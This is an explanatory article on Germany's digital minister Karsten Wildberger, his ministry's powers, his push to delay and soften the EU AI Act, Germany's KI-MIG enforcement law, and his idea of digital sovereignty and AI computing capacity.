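# Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, on AI regulation and the AI Act

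## Who is Karsten Wildberger, and what can his ministry decide about AI?

Karsten Wildberger is a German physicist, business executive and politician. He has served under Chancellor Friedrich Merz since 6 May 2025 as Germany's first Federal Minister for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation. His ministry leads Germany's work on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which he has pressed the EU to delay and lighten. Since the summer of 2026 he has also warned about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and called for international supervision. He has a vote on the AI Act and considerable influence over its enforcement in Germany, but almost no formal power over the companies that build the most capable AI models, because EU law makes the European Commission responsible for supervising them.

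### Career

Wildberger, born in Gießen in 1969, studied physics in Munich and Aachen and finished his doctorate in 1997 at RWTH Aachen University and the Jülich Research Centre. The science foundation Falling Walls' profile *Karsten Wildberger* gives his field as solid-state and computational physics; he developed methods for calculating the properties of layered metals. The German government's official CV, *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, lists jobs at the Boston Consulting Group and Deutsche Telekom's mobile arm, T-Mobile, followed by board posts at Vodafone in Romania and Britain, Telstra in Australia and the German energy company E.ON. From 2021 to 2025 he was chief executive of Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn.

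These companies use a lot of software written by others, and none of them develops large AI models. However, in 2019, while at E.ON, Wildberger and Juan Bernabé-Moreno published a paper proposing a framework to make AI easier for subject experts to understand. The framework uses fuzzy linguistic methods, which express quantities in graded everyday words such as "rather high".

His appointment was a surprise, Euronews (2025) reported, because he had run a group with about 1,000 shops in eleven countries but had no political experience. He joined Merz's party, the centre-right CDU, only in May 2025, but he had already been vice-president of the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association close to the party, and had sat on its presidium with Merz. *New Digital Minister*, published by the German technology news site heise online, reported that he passed the vice-presidency to a board member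 of the software company SAP within a week of taking office but kept a seat on the executive committee. LobbyControl, which campaigns for transparency in lobbying, had already criticised his prominent role in the association and wants ministers to keep political office separate from lobbying posts, even honorary ones. MediaMarkt-Saturn was also one of the association's main sponsors.

In its September 2024 paper *Prioritäten der 21. Legislaturperiode*, the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU called for a ministry like Wildberger's. It wanted a federal digital ministry with its own budget, rights to intervene in other ministries' work and a veto over digital projects that departed from its strategy. One reason was the AI Act, which four federal ministries and the states would otherwise have to implement together. The paper does not mention Wildberger, and many others wanted the same thing, including the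 Greens, now in opposition, so it is little evidence that he helped design his own post.

### How the ministry came about

Before 2025, the transport minister was also responsible for digital affairs. The CDU promised a separate digital ministry in its December 2024 election manifesto, arguing that "future technologies need freedom, the state needs clear responsibilities" (Kroet, 2025, *German centre-right win heralds likely digital ministry*). Two industry associations, eco and Bitkom, also called for one. After the election, the CDU, its Bavarian sister party CSU and the Social Democrats included the ministry in their coalition agreement and gave it to the CDU (heise online, *Digital policy*).

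Merz created the ministry by decree on 6 May 2025. The *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), shows where each of its powers came from. The Transport Ministry handed over digital and data policy and the telecoms networks. The Interior Ministry transferred responsibility for digital administration and the management of federal IT, the Economics Ministry for the digital economy and digital sovereignty, and the Finance Ministry for most of the government's IT service provider. The Chancellery handed over the basic questions of digital policy, and the Justice Ministry handed over the lead on implementing the AI Act in Germany.

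A general clause near the end of the decree, as important for AI as that last transfer, provides that every transferred responsibility includes its European and international side. The ministry that implements the AI Act at home therefore also prepares Germany's position on it in Brussels. Under the previous government, the Economics Ministry and the Justice Ministry shared responsibility for the Act. According to heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"*, that arrangement caused repeated irritation and long rounds of coordination, above all over Germany's position in the EU.

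Some digital responsibilities lie with other ministries. The decree assigns AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres planned with EU support, to the Research Ministry, along with technology development and the federal innovation agency SPRIND. The Interior Ministry kept legal oversight of the Federal Office for Information Security. Wildberger steered the KI-MIG, Germany's enforcement law for the AI Act, but the Economics Ministry kept legal supervision of the law's central authority, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks and now also coordinates AI supervision.

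He did get a right of approval over other ministries' IT spending, which is new in German government. *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the federal government's answer to the Greens in parliament, explains how this works. A ministry needs Wildberger's consent for IT spending of at least €500,000 a year or €3 million over a project's lifetime, and for smaller projects of strategic importance. Defence, the security authorities and the tax administration are exempt. By the end of March 2026 his officials had looked at more than 200 projects, attached comments or conditions to more than 50 and rejected a few. The caseload grew tenfold in April as ministries prepared their 2027 budgets, and AI is one of the points his officials examine most closely in that round. This is a real veto, though narrower than the one the Wirtschaftsrat had asked for. It covers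 AI that the federal administration buys for itself, but doesn't affect what private companies may build or sell.

The ministry's budget gives little detail on AI. Parliament's budget committee approved about €4.47 billion for 2026, according to heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026*. Of this, €1.36 billion is the ministry's core budget and €3.11 billion comes from a special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. Nearly €2.3 billion is for broadband, and about €222 million is for a heading that covers network technology, digital sovereignty and the use of AI. The draft for 2027 is larger, at €1.44 billion plus €3.75 billion from the special fund, according to Wildberger's September budget speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Broadband is again the biggest item he named.

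The ministry took time to staff. In a speech to parliament on 7 May (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026), Wildberger said it started with seven people and an empty office and grew to 550 employees within the year. The figures in the government's answer to the Greens add up to about 546 posts transferred from the Chancellery and five ministries, more than half of them from the Interior Ministry. The Justice Ministry transferred 29, covering its work on cutting bureaucracy as well as the AI Act. At the end of April 2026, Wildberger's ministry had 109 vacancies, 13 of them in the department for digital policy and the economy.

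That department also contains the AI unit. In its organisation chart of May 2026, the ministry, BMDS (2026) by its German initials, places the unit in a subdivision called "Economy, Data and AI", next to the units for the digital economy and for computing infrastructure. A different department runs AI for the federal administration, under a Chief AI Officer. The officials responsible for AI policy therefore work alongside those who promote the industry, which is fairly common in governments but useful context for the ministry's positions.

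The Greens had supported the creation of the ministry but criticised its first year. In the preamble to their questions, they complained that there had been delays, that the ministry's own IT system had been running for only a few weeks, and that Germany had less influence on European digital policy than it should. The government replied that it had overcome the difficulties to be expected with a new ministry. It is undisputed that the ministry depended on other ministries' computers until the end of March 2026.

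### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is meant to impose greater duties where what an AI system does carries more risk. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk on its page *AI Act*.

The top category now consists of nine uses that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, which was added in 2026 and takes effect that December, covers AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

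Below the bans come high-risk systems, which are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Their providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A system can fall into this class in two ways:

- It is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, and that needs an outside assessment under that law. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example, and so are some safety functions in machines.
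- Its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive purposes. Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan belongs here, as do remote biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure.

A German manufacturer of medical devices or machine tools will mostly worry about Annex I, because it already has to satisfy one set of safety rules and the AI Act adds another. A bank or a personnel department has to deal with Annex III.

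Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency rules, so that a person talking to a chatbot knows it is a machine. The lowest level, which covers most AI in use, carries no new duties of this kind.

This scheme fits systems with a definite purpose, but the same large language model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply to the model itself, however people later use it. Developers must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The most capable models count as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft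 and attack.

Under the original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for Annex III systems, were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products on 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU postponed the dates for the high-risk rules, as Wildberger had demanded.

### Who decides what

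Germany cannot change these rules alone. The AI Act is an EU regulation that binds companies directly, so a national government cannot soften or suspend its duties at home. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and its *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025) states that the Act must be amended the same way it was adopted, through the ordinary legislative procedure. Under that procedure, the Commission makes a proposal, then the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, each work out a position and must negotiate and agree on one text.

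In the Council, a proposal normally needs the support of 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has somewhat under a fifth of that population, more than any other member, but blocking a law takes at least four states, so Germany still needs allies. Wildberger also needs the agreement of the rest of the cabinet, including the Social Democrats, before he can commit the German vote. Having one lead ministry makes that agreement easier to reach than it was before 2025.

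A national minister has more discretion over enforcement. Member states choose the authorities that check most AI systems on their market, and decide how many staff those authorities get and how much advice they offer companies. Staffing levels can make a strict law mild in practice, or a mild law strict.

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Suppose a German company uses an American developer's language model to build software that ranks job applicants, then sells that software. The German authorities check the ranking software because it is a high-risk system under Annex III. The AI Office judges whether the developer has properly tested and documented the underlying model.

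The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have moved more supervision to Brussels. The AI Office would have supervised many AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill from existing staff, and said national authorities would have less to do.

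The AI agents that Wildberger now warns about run on general-purpose models, and the most capable agents run on models with systemic risk. He can raise concerns about such a model with the Commission or other governments, and he can use his approval right to keep a product out of much of the federal administration. He cannot order the model's developer to run a safety test or hand over its documentation.

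## What did he want changed in the AI Act, and how is Germany enforcing it?

Wildberger wanted the EU to delay the rules for high-risk systems by a year and to remove or narrow several duties. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules, in some cases for longer than Germany had asked, but kept most of the duties. Germany enforces the Act through the KI-MIG, which divides supervision among existing authorities. Wildberger defends this as the leaner solution, while the German states wanted one central authority to do more of the work.

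### How the demand for delay developed

In May 2025, his first month in office, Wildberger argued that regulation must not slow innovation. Late that month, around his appearance at the Berlin digital conference re:publica, he called for companies to get more time to implement the AI Act. He also thought some of its provisions were already outdated, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: Wildberger discusses implementation pause* (2025). He told Table.Media that he wanted a "lean approach" to the German law enforcing the Act and would take the bill to the cabinet as soon as possible.

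He gave a more specific reason on 6 June 2025, when the EU's telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg. Table.Media reported him saying that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" because the technical standards were late. The standards matter because the Act describes its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and a standard turns that into something a company can test. A company that follows the official standards is also legally presumed to comply. Without them, it has to guess what will be enough and may have to redo the work later.

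Other politicians asked for the same or more. At the Luxembourg meeting, the Czech deputy industry minister proposed a two-year postponement and Denmark's digital minister wanted a moratorium on all new digital rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, says he was the first to demand the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, objected that even discussing a delay made companies less willing to apply EU rules. This is a fair objection, since a delay favors companies that waited over those that prepared on time. But she did not rule out a delay if the standards were not ready.

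Germany sent its formal position paper to Brussels on 23 October 2025, according to its comments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). In November, at a summit in Berlin, Germany and France jointly called for a twelve-month delay. The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the next day. The joint call came too late to shape the proposal, but the other governments learned from it how two of the largest member states intended to vote.

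### The ten-page list

The ten-page October paper requested much more than the delay. It was the position of the whole government, and the ministries had negotiated over it for weeks, according to heise online's critical analysis, *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* attributed the requests to Wildberger's ministry.

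Wildberger wanted a one-year delay for Annexes I and III of the AI Act, mainly because the standards were late. A delay makes the people the rules protect, such as patients, job applicants and borrowers, wait longer for the safeguards.

Germany wanted to delete the **fundamental rights impact assessment** without a replacement. This duty requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that assess customers to set out whom certain high-risk systems could harm, and what they will do about it, before using them. The Act lets these organisations build on the assessment of risks to personal data that many of them already have to do under data protection law. This weakens the usual argument for deletion, which is that the two assessments duplicate each other, and means that deletion would save less work than it appears to. heise online objected that discrimination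 learned from training data had been one of the main concerns when the EU wrote the Act.

Article 63 of the Act lets microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 employees and an annual turnover below €2 million, simplify parts of their quality management system, meaning their written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Their other duties still apply. Germany wanted to extend this relief to all small and medium-sized companies, with up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover. The natural argument for the change is that compliance paperwork weighs more heavily on a company with 30 employees than on a large corporation. heise online overstates the effect when it says the change would have exempted 99 per cent of EU companies from many of the Act's duties. Its stronger objection is that a digital company can affect a great many people with very few employees.

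**A wider research exception.** The Act does not cover research and development before a system goes on sale, except for tests under real-world conditions. Germany wanted to exempt these tests too, which is understandable because developers of medical or industrial AI often learn whether a system works only by trying it in a hospital or a factory. heise online feared that this would completely erode the rules, because training a model is always research and development and any company can use the exception. This seems too pessimistic because the exception ends when the product reaches the market, but the people a company tests its system on would still lose protection.

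Germany wanted criteria for systemic risk that go beyond the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Compute is a crude measure, since better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less of it. But developers can calculate it in advance, while they can argue for months about whether a model is dangerous. The Commission can already classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other features, such as its number of users. The German proposal could have made the rules stricter or looser, depending on the criteria.

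The government also asked for consistent definitions across EU laws. For example, the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define "placing on the market" differently.

### What the EU agreed

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. They had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They had little time left because the original rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

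*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amended Act, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I:

| High-risk systems | Original date | German request | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | one year later | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | one year later | 2 August 2028 |

Germany therefore got exactly what it wanted for products and four months more than it wanted for sensitive uses. It is unclear how much of this was Wildberger's doing, since several governments wanted a delay and the Commission itself proposed one. The draft law's preamble cited the late standards, which was his reason, and also member states' slowness in setting up their supervision. Germany was one of the slow states. Ireland's remarks in the Council of the EU's compilation show that Germany had even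 suggested a later deadline for naming national authorities, or a pause before the Commission could act against countries that missed the deadline.

The EU also went further than the German list on machinery. It moved AI in machines to Section B of Annex I, where the product's own safety law applies instead of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's report on the KI-MIG. This substantially benefits Germany's machine builders, who no longer have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

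Smaller companies also got some relief. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* mentions eased requirements for certain categories of business, and the Council's draft extended existing help for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

Germany had less success with its other requests. The presumption at 10²⁵ operations remains. Companies still need approval to test high-risk systems under real-world conditions, so Germany did not get the broad research exception it wanted. Wildberger's government had also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment appears to have survived, since his enforcement law, the KI-MIG, published four days after the omnibus, provides for fines of up to €50,000 for anyone who fails to carry it out.

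The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by adding the ban on AI that generates abusive sexual material. Spain had proposed a new ban during the negotiations, and Finland warned that such additions could delay the whole law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### An example: software that screens job applicants

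ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus* lists recruitment among the Annex III uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The later date would apply to the German company in the earlier example, which sells software for ranking job applicants.

Under the old timetable, the company would have had until the summer of 2026 to examine its training data for bias, document how the software works, design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it, and assess whether it meets the requirements. Employers using the software would have had to assign competent staff to supervise it by then. The new deadline for all of this is sixteen months later.

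An applicant whom the software ranks poorly in early 2027 therefore can't rely on these safeguards. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, as does the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The delay can also have a lasting effect, because more products will be on sale before the rules start, and the Act largely exempts such high-risk systems unless their design later changes significantly.

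Most private employers in this example do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so abolishing the requirement would have made no difference to them. It would have mattered if a public authority had used the software.

### Who supervises what in Germany

The KI-MIG adds no duties for companies to those in the AI Act, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains. It mainly settles who enforces them. The full text, published as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) in the Bundesgesetzblatt, divides the work as follows:

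- Authorities that already check a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, also check the AI in it. Many of these are state authorities.
- BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI directly connected with regulated financial business, such as credit scoring.
- The states supervise AI in their own public bodies, which include schools and police forces, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
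- The Federal Network Agency supervises the rest.

So the agency would normally check the applicant-ranking software, even if a bank used it, because hiring staff is not financial business. If the software's provider broke the main high-risk rules, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An employer that failed to give a rejected applicant the explanation the Act requires could be fined up to €50,000. Public bodies do not pay fines.

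A coordination centre at the agency shares expertise with the other authorities and tries to get them to interpret the Act the same way. The agency also takes complaints from the public and passes them to the responsible authority. It must run at least one test environment, or *Reallabor*, where companies can try out AI under supervision. Small companies, universities and research institutes get priority. Companies that want to test a high-risk system outside a *Reallabor* must submit a plan, which counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

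### The dispute over a central authority

Wildberger presented the bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 20 March 2026. He said that well-made EU rules could be an advantage for Germany, but that if Europe regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards. He described a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20 per cent more efficient and whose first customer was American, because the legal framework in the United States was faster and simpler. The story supports his wish for lighter rules, but has little to do with which authority should enforce them.

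Wildberger argued that companies should keep the contacts they know and that the state should use expertise it already has. He said there would be no "new AI super-authority with a huge overhead" and no expensive national extras. He also said the constitution limited centralisation, though more of it might seem obvious from an official's point of view.

Committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, had reached the opposite conclusion four days earlier. In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), they warned that leaving product supervision with the existing authorities would scatter it across more than fifty of them. They argued that German manufacturers compete with foreign sellers who offer non-compliant products online, and need a strong authority to stop those sellers. They added that AI specialists are scarce, so the authorities would compete for the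 same people.

On 27 March the full Bundesrat asked for the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in regulated products as well. It praised the government for adding no national requirements. In its reply, printed in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), the government said that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or toy that contains it, so one authority should assess both. It added that the affected industries had widely asked for this.

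This is a reasonable practical argument but not a constitutional one, and EU law allows a country to choose a different authority for AI in products. The constitution is a more serious obstacle where a federal agency would supervise the states' own schools and police. The Bundesrat suggested that willing states could hand over this supervision by treaty. The government said it would consider the idea, but the final law does not include it.

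The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, among them the heads of the Federal Network Agency and the Federal Office for Information Security, the federal data protection commissioner, and representatives of the industry association Bitkom and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. According to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*, Bitkom feared that different states would judge identical systems differently; AlgorithmWatch criticised the lack of a compulsory public register of the AI that authorities use; and data protection authorities wanted to supervise the most sensitive systems themselves.

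The law creates a three-member chamber to supervise these systems, which include AI in policing, border control and the courts. The AI Act requires the supervisor to be as independent as a data protection authority. The chamber takes no instructions, but its members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. The Left party doubted that this meets the requirement, and the Bundesrat asked the government to check again. The government replied that it had already checked and found no breach. Simmons & Simmons consider the question open and expect it to be tested once the chamber starts making decisions. They also note that nobody can issue a binding ruling when two German authorities disagree about the Act, whereas EU data protection law has a procedure for this.

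heise online cites an estimate that puts the running costs of the decentralised model at €33.1 million a year for the states and €15.9 million for the federal government. The states complained that the bill had put their one-off costs at only €28,000.

### The final law

EU countries had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but Germany's cabinet did not adopt the implementing bill until 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. That was almost nine months after Wildberger had promised to move quickly.

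Parliament kept his basic model. The coalition's amendments, which the committee adopted on 10 June, allow the coordination centre to offer training and guidance on its own initiative and to set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. They also add a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. The digital committee will consult outside experts twice a year, which critics considered a poor substitute for an independent advisory board. The Greens complained that the amendments reflected too little of what experts had said at the hearing and left supervision too weak.

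The Bundestag passed the KI-MIG on 11 June 2026 with the votes of the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats. The far-right AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, heise online reported, although the Left had abstained in committee the day before. Bitkom welcomed the legal certainty in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The Bundesrat consented on 10 July, after an attempt to send the law to the chambers' joint mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The law entered into force on 29 July 2026, nearly a year after the EU deadline.

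Parliament also required the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months and again within three years. The first evaluation is due by the end of January 2028. The rules for Annex III systems will have applied for less than two months by then, because of the delay Wildberger sought.

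## What does he mean by digital sovereignty, and how should Germany build and use AI?

Wildberger uses "digital sovereignty" to mean that Germany and Europe can choose, control and increasingly build their own digital technology, while still buying from American suppliers. He wants a European AI model that can compete with the best and four times as much computing capacity for AI in Germany by 2030. He also wants the state to use AI itself. Critics object that his idea of sovereignty is loose enough to include American cloud services and closed models, and that he has been too close to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

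### Why he thinks buying AI is not enough

Wildberger told parliament in May 2026 that Germany had watched for 30 years while others built the internet, the cloud and the platform economy and set the standards for them. He thinks AI offers a chance to catch up, perhaps the last one. "We don't just use AI, we build it," he said, adding that this requires Europe to have its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem of companies. He had made the economic case to Reuters in October 2025, saying that Germany and the EU had to take part in the digital sector "as players" rather than as customers, as they do now.

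Commenting on the Pope's encyclical on AI, Wildberger told the *Rheinische Post* that Europe must design technology itself if that technology is to serve people, according to osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Ethically Designed AI to Ensure European Digital Sovereignty*. He said regulation alone was not enough and called ethical AI from Germany and Europe a precondition for democratic self-determination.

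This has some merit, because the developer of a language model chooses its training data, decides which requests it should refuse and influences how it answers politically disputed questions. Anyone who buys the model can only partly change those choices. The AI Act can ban certain uses and require tests, but it leaves most such choices to the developer. A European model wouldn't necessarily have better values, since a German company has commercial interests too and would probably train on much of the same internet text.

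The third strand is security. In July 2026, after an incident during an OpenAI test, Wildberger urged Europe to become self-sufficient in AI faster (Asharq Al-Awsat, *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach*, 2026). On 27 September he warned that Germany was becoming more dependent on non-European AI because US companies dominate the field (FinanzNachrichten.de, *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI*, 2026).

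His remedy is a European "frontier model", one of the most capable in the world. "Security is not only military," he told the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, according to osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model*. He did not rule out state help with the first big increase in computing capacity, which he would regard as a matter of national security, but he wants the project to support itself afterwards. That looks difficult, because a frontier model is out of date within months and its developer has to keep paying for new training runs. A European company could only do that with many paying customers or very patient investors. Wildberger nevertheless thinks Europe can still catch up, according to inFranken.de's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich*.

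### The Berlin summit and the Franco-German definition

Germany and France held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Merz and Wildberger reaffirmed the goal there, and the two countries made their joint call to delay parts of the AI Act. When the Greens asked the following spring what the ministry was doing with the results, the federal government named a Franco-German task force as the main outcome. Its ministries were still working on a definition of "digital sovereignty".

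Germany and France published a joint definition on 17 June 2026, seven months after the summit, at the start of the Paris technology fair VivaTech. Officials from Wildberger's ministry, the Chancellery and France's Directorate General for Enterprise wrote it. The full text, in BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), defines digital sovereignty as the ability to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" independently and securely, so that a state, an authority or a company has the final say over what it does.

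People who call for digital sovereignty can mean European ownership, legal control, a choice of suppliers or open source software. The definition includes all four, in different strengths:

- The supplier's top holding company should have its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions that depend on the risk, in a trusted partner country.
- Suppliers should comply with EU law and disclose their dependence on other countries. Legal and technical barriers should limit foreign access to data where that access would endanger sovereignty.
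- Customers should be able to change supplier within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, which requires modular systems, open interfaces and a plan for leaving.
- Open source "can and should play an important role" in making such changes possible, but it is not a condition.

The definition also covers research and skills, the share of economic value created in Europe, and resilient infrastructure. It is meant to be applied flexibly, so a product that does badly on one dimension can make up for it on another, and riskier uses face stricter requirements. This flexibility is sensible for a low-risk use like a city library's website, but it makes it hard to say that any particular product fails. The two governments describe trusted partners as countries that respect human rights, democratic principles, the rule of law and basic data protection standards. They do not list any, so it is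 unclear whether the United States is one.

The paper is not binding. It commits no money, sets no conditions for what private companies buy, and does not cover defence or national security. Its practical value therefore depends on whether the EU uses it in legislation. Wildberger wants as many member states as possible to support it and wants to include the subject in coming EU laws. The obvious candidate is the Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the Commission's package on technological sovereignty.

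Germany and France also announced that they would revive the Franco-German Forum for the Future, a platform for companies and other private organisations. Its first tasks include drawing up a catalogue of sovereign products and a common method for assessing Europe's critical dependencies. Germany could use such a method at home. The Greens had asked why the government still had no regular overview of the federal administration's digital dependencies, and the government answered that it already knew the urgent problems from studies carried out in 2019, 2021 and 2025. The 2025 study was about large language models in the administration, a subject on which studies quickly become outdated.

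### Can an American cloud be sovereign?

In January 2026 Wildberger attended the opening of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which a German subsidiary of the company runs. According to Beckedahl (2026), in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, he told the public broadcaster ARD on 1 November that some US suppliers now build sovereign solutions and that no data would flow out of them. Markus Beckedahl, a long-standing digital rights campaigner, thinks the minister has fallen for the companies' marketing.

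Under the Franco-German criteria, a service like Amazon's has some clear strengths, because its data centre and staff are in Europe. But its top holding company is American, so it passes the ownership test only if the United States counts as a trusted partner and the use is not too risky. It could also make up for its ownership with strengths on other criteria.

Beckedahl doubts the promise about data because the US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies and their subsidiaries. He adds that a representative of Microsoft France could not guarantee under oath that no data would go to US authorities. His more serious objection is that a customer who gets updates and licences from the United States can be cut off, wherever the servers are. He gives two cases from the previous eighteen months: US sanctions cut off judges at the International Criminal Court from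 American digital services, and President Trump used export controls to have models from the AI developer Anthropic switched off. A German data centre with German staff would not have helped in either case if the software depended on the American parent.

Wildberger thinks Europe should reduce its dependence without turning away from American suppliers. German companies need alternatives, he said in October 2025, for example in where they store data and who operates the infrastructure (Rinke and Murray (2025), in *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says*). An American sovereign cloud is an improvement for a company that wants to keep its customer data in Europe, but a government that has to keep working during a dispute with Washington needs to be able to stop using it. To make that possible, Beckedahl wants the state to set an exit date for every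 interim solution and to use its own orders to help European and open source suppliers grow. By his account, the federal government alone pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licences. The exit dates would fit well with the June definition, which calls for exit plans.

Beckedahl had criticised the wider policy a few days earlier in the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026). He says the government believes Germany will be safe once American companies have built enough data centres there, because the two countries will be so closely tied. He also objects to plans for the German intelligence services to handle secrets with Google's cloud software. The Franco-German definition could not stop this even if it were binding, because it excludes national security.

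### Canada, Aleph Alpha and open models

Germany's main partnership outside Europe is the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Canada. Its chief result so far is that the Canadian AI developer Cohere bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha, Menhard (2026) reports in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* for the Catholic news agency KNA. Wildberger described the deal to parliament as two companies growing together into a "German-Canadian AI champion" valued at about 20 billion US dollars. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is the infrastructure partner.

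The deal puts a much larger company behind Aleph Alpha's staff and customers, and Canada easily fits the description of a trusted partner. However, the valuation reflects what investors think the business is worth, not how much anyone will spend on AI in Germany. The sale of a German AI developer to a foreign one is also a little odd as proof that Germany builds its own AI. Wildberger said in the same speech that there was no sovereignty without "own models", and the deal meets that condition only if "own" includes Canadian models.

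Menhard complains that neither Wildberger nor anyone else in the government has explained what "sovereign AI" means. It could mean models developed in Europe or open source models from anywhere. The June definition partly answers this, since it covers AI and favours suppliers from Europe or trusted countries. But it contains no test specifically for AI models, so the complaint is still partly justified.

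Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, told Menhard that only open source models and applications give users full control. She pointed out that the most capable models used in Germany come from the United States and that suppliers have built them deeply into ordinary programs and operating systems. She welcomed the government's attention to AI, but said the debate at its Digital Summit in November 2026 had little content and no positive vision of how the technology could serve society.

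Open models solve the problem of being cut off, because an authority can download the model and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. Cohere's closed models offer less protection, even with a German company supplying the infrastructure. Open models do less to address Wildberger's argument about values, because whoever trained the model chose its data and behaviour. Users can retrain an open model, but few can afford to train one from scratch. Europe would need models that are both open and trained in Europe to get everything he is asking for.

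### Computing power

Wildberger's data centre strategy aims to double Germany's total capacity by 2030 and quadruple the part used for AI. The industry measures capacity by the electricity data centres draw. The federal government has cited two estimates of demand for AI computing. The consultancy Deloitte expects it to triple from 1.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 4.8 gigawatts in 2030, while a study called KIRA puts it at 4.2 gigawatts as early as 2028. If AI capacity roughly matched demand in 2025, quadrupling it would be enough to meet Deloitte's forecast. On the KIRA estimate, most of the new capacity would be needed by 2028.

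The government warned that such forecasts are very uncertain and give few details of their assumptions. Computers drawing 4.8 gigawatts around the clock would use about 42 terawatt-hours a year, somewhat under a tenth of Germany's present electricity consumption.

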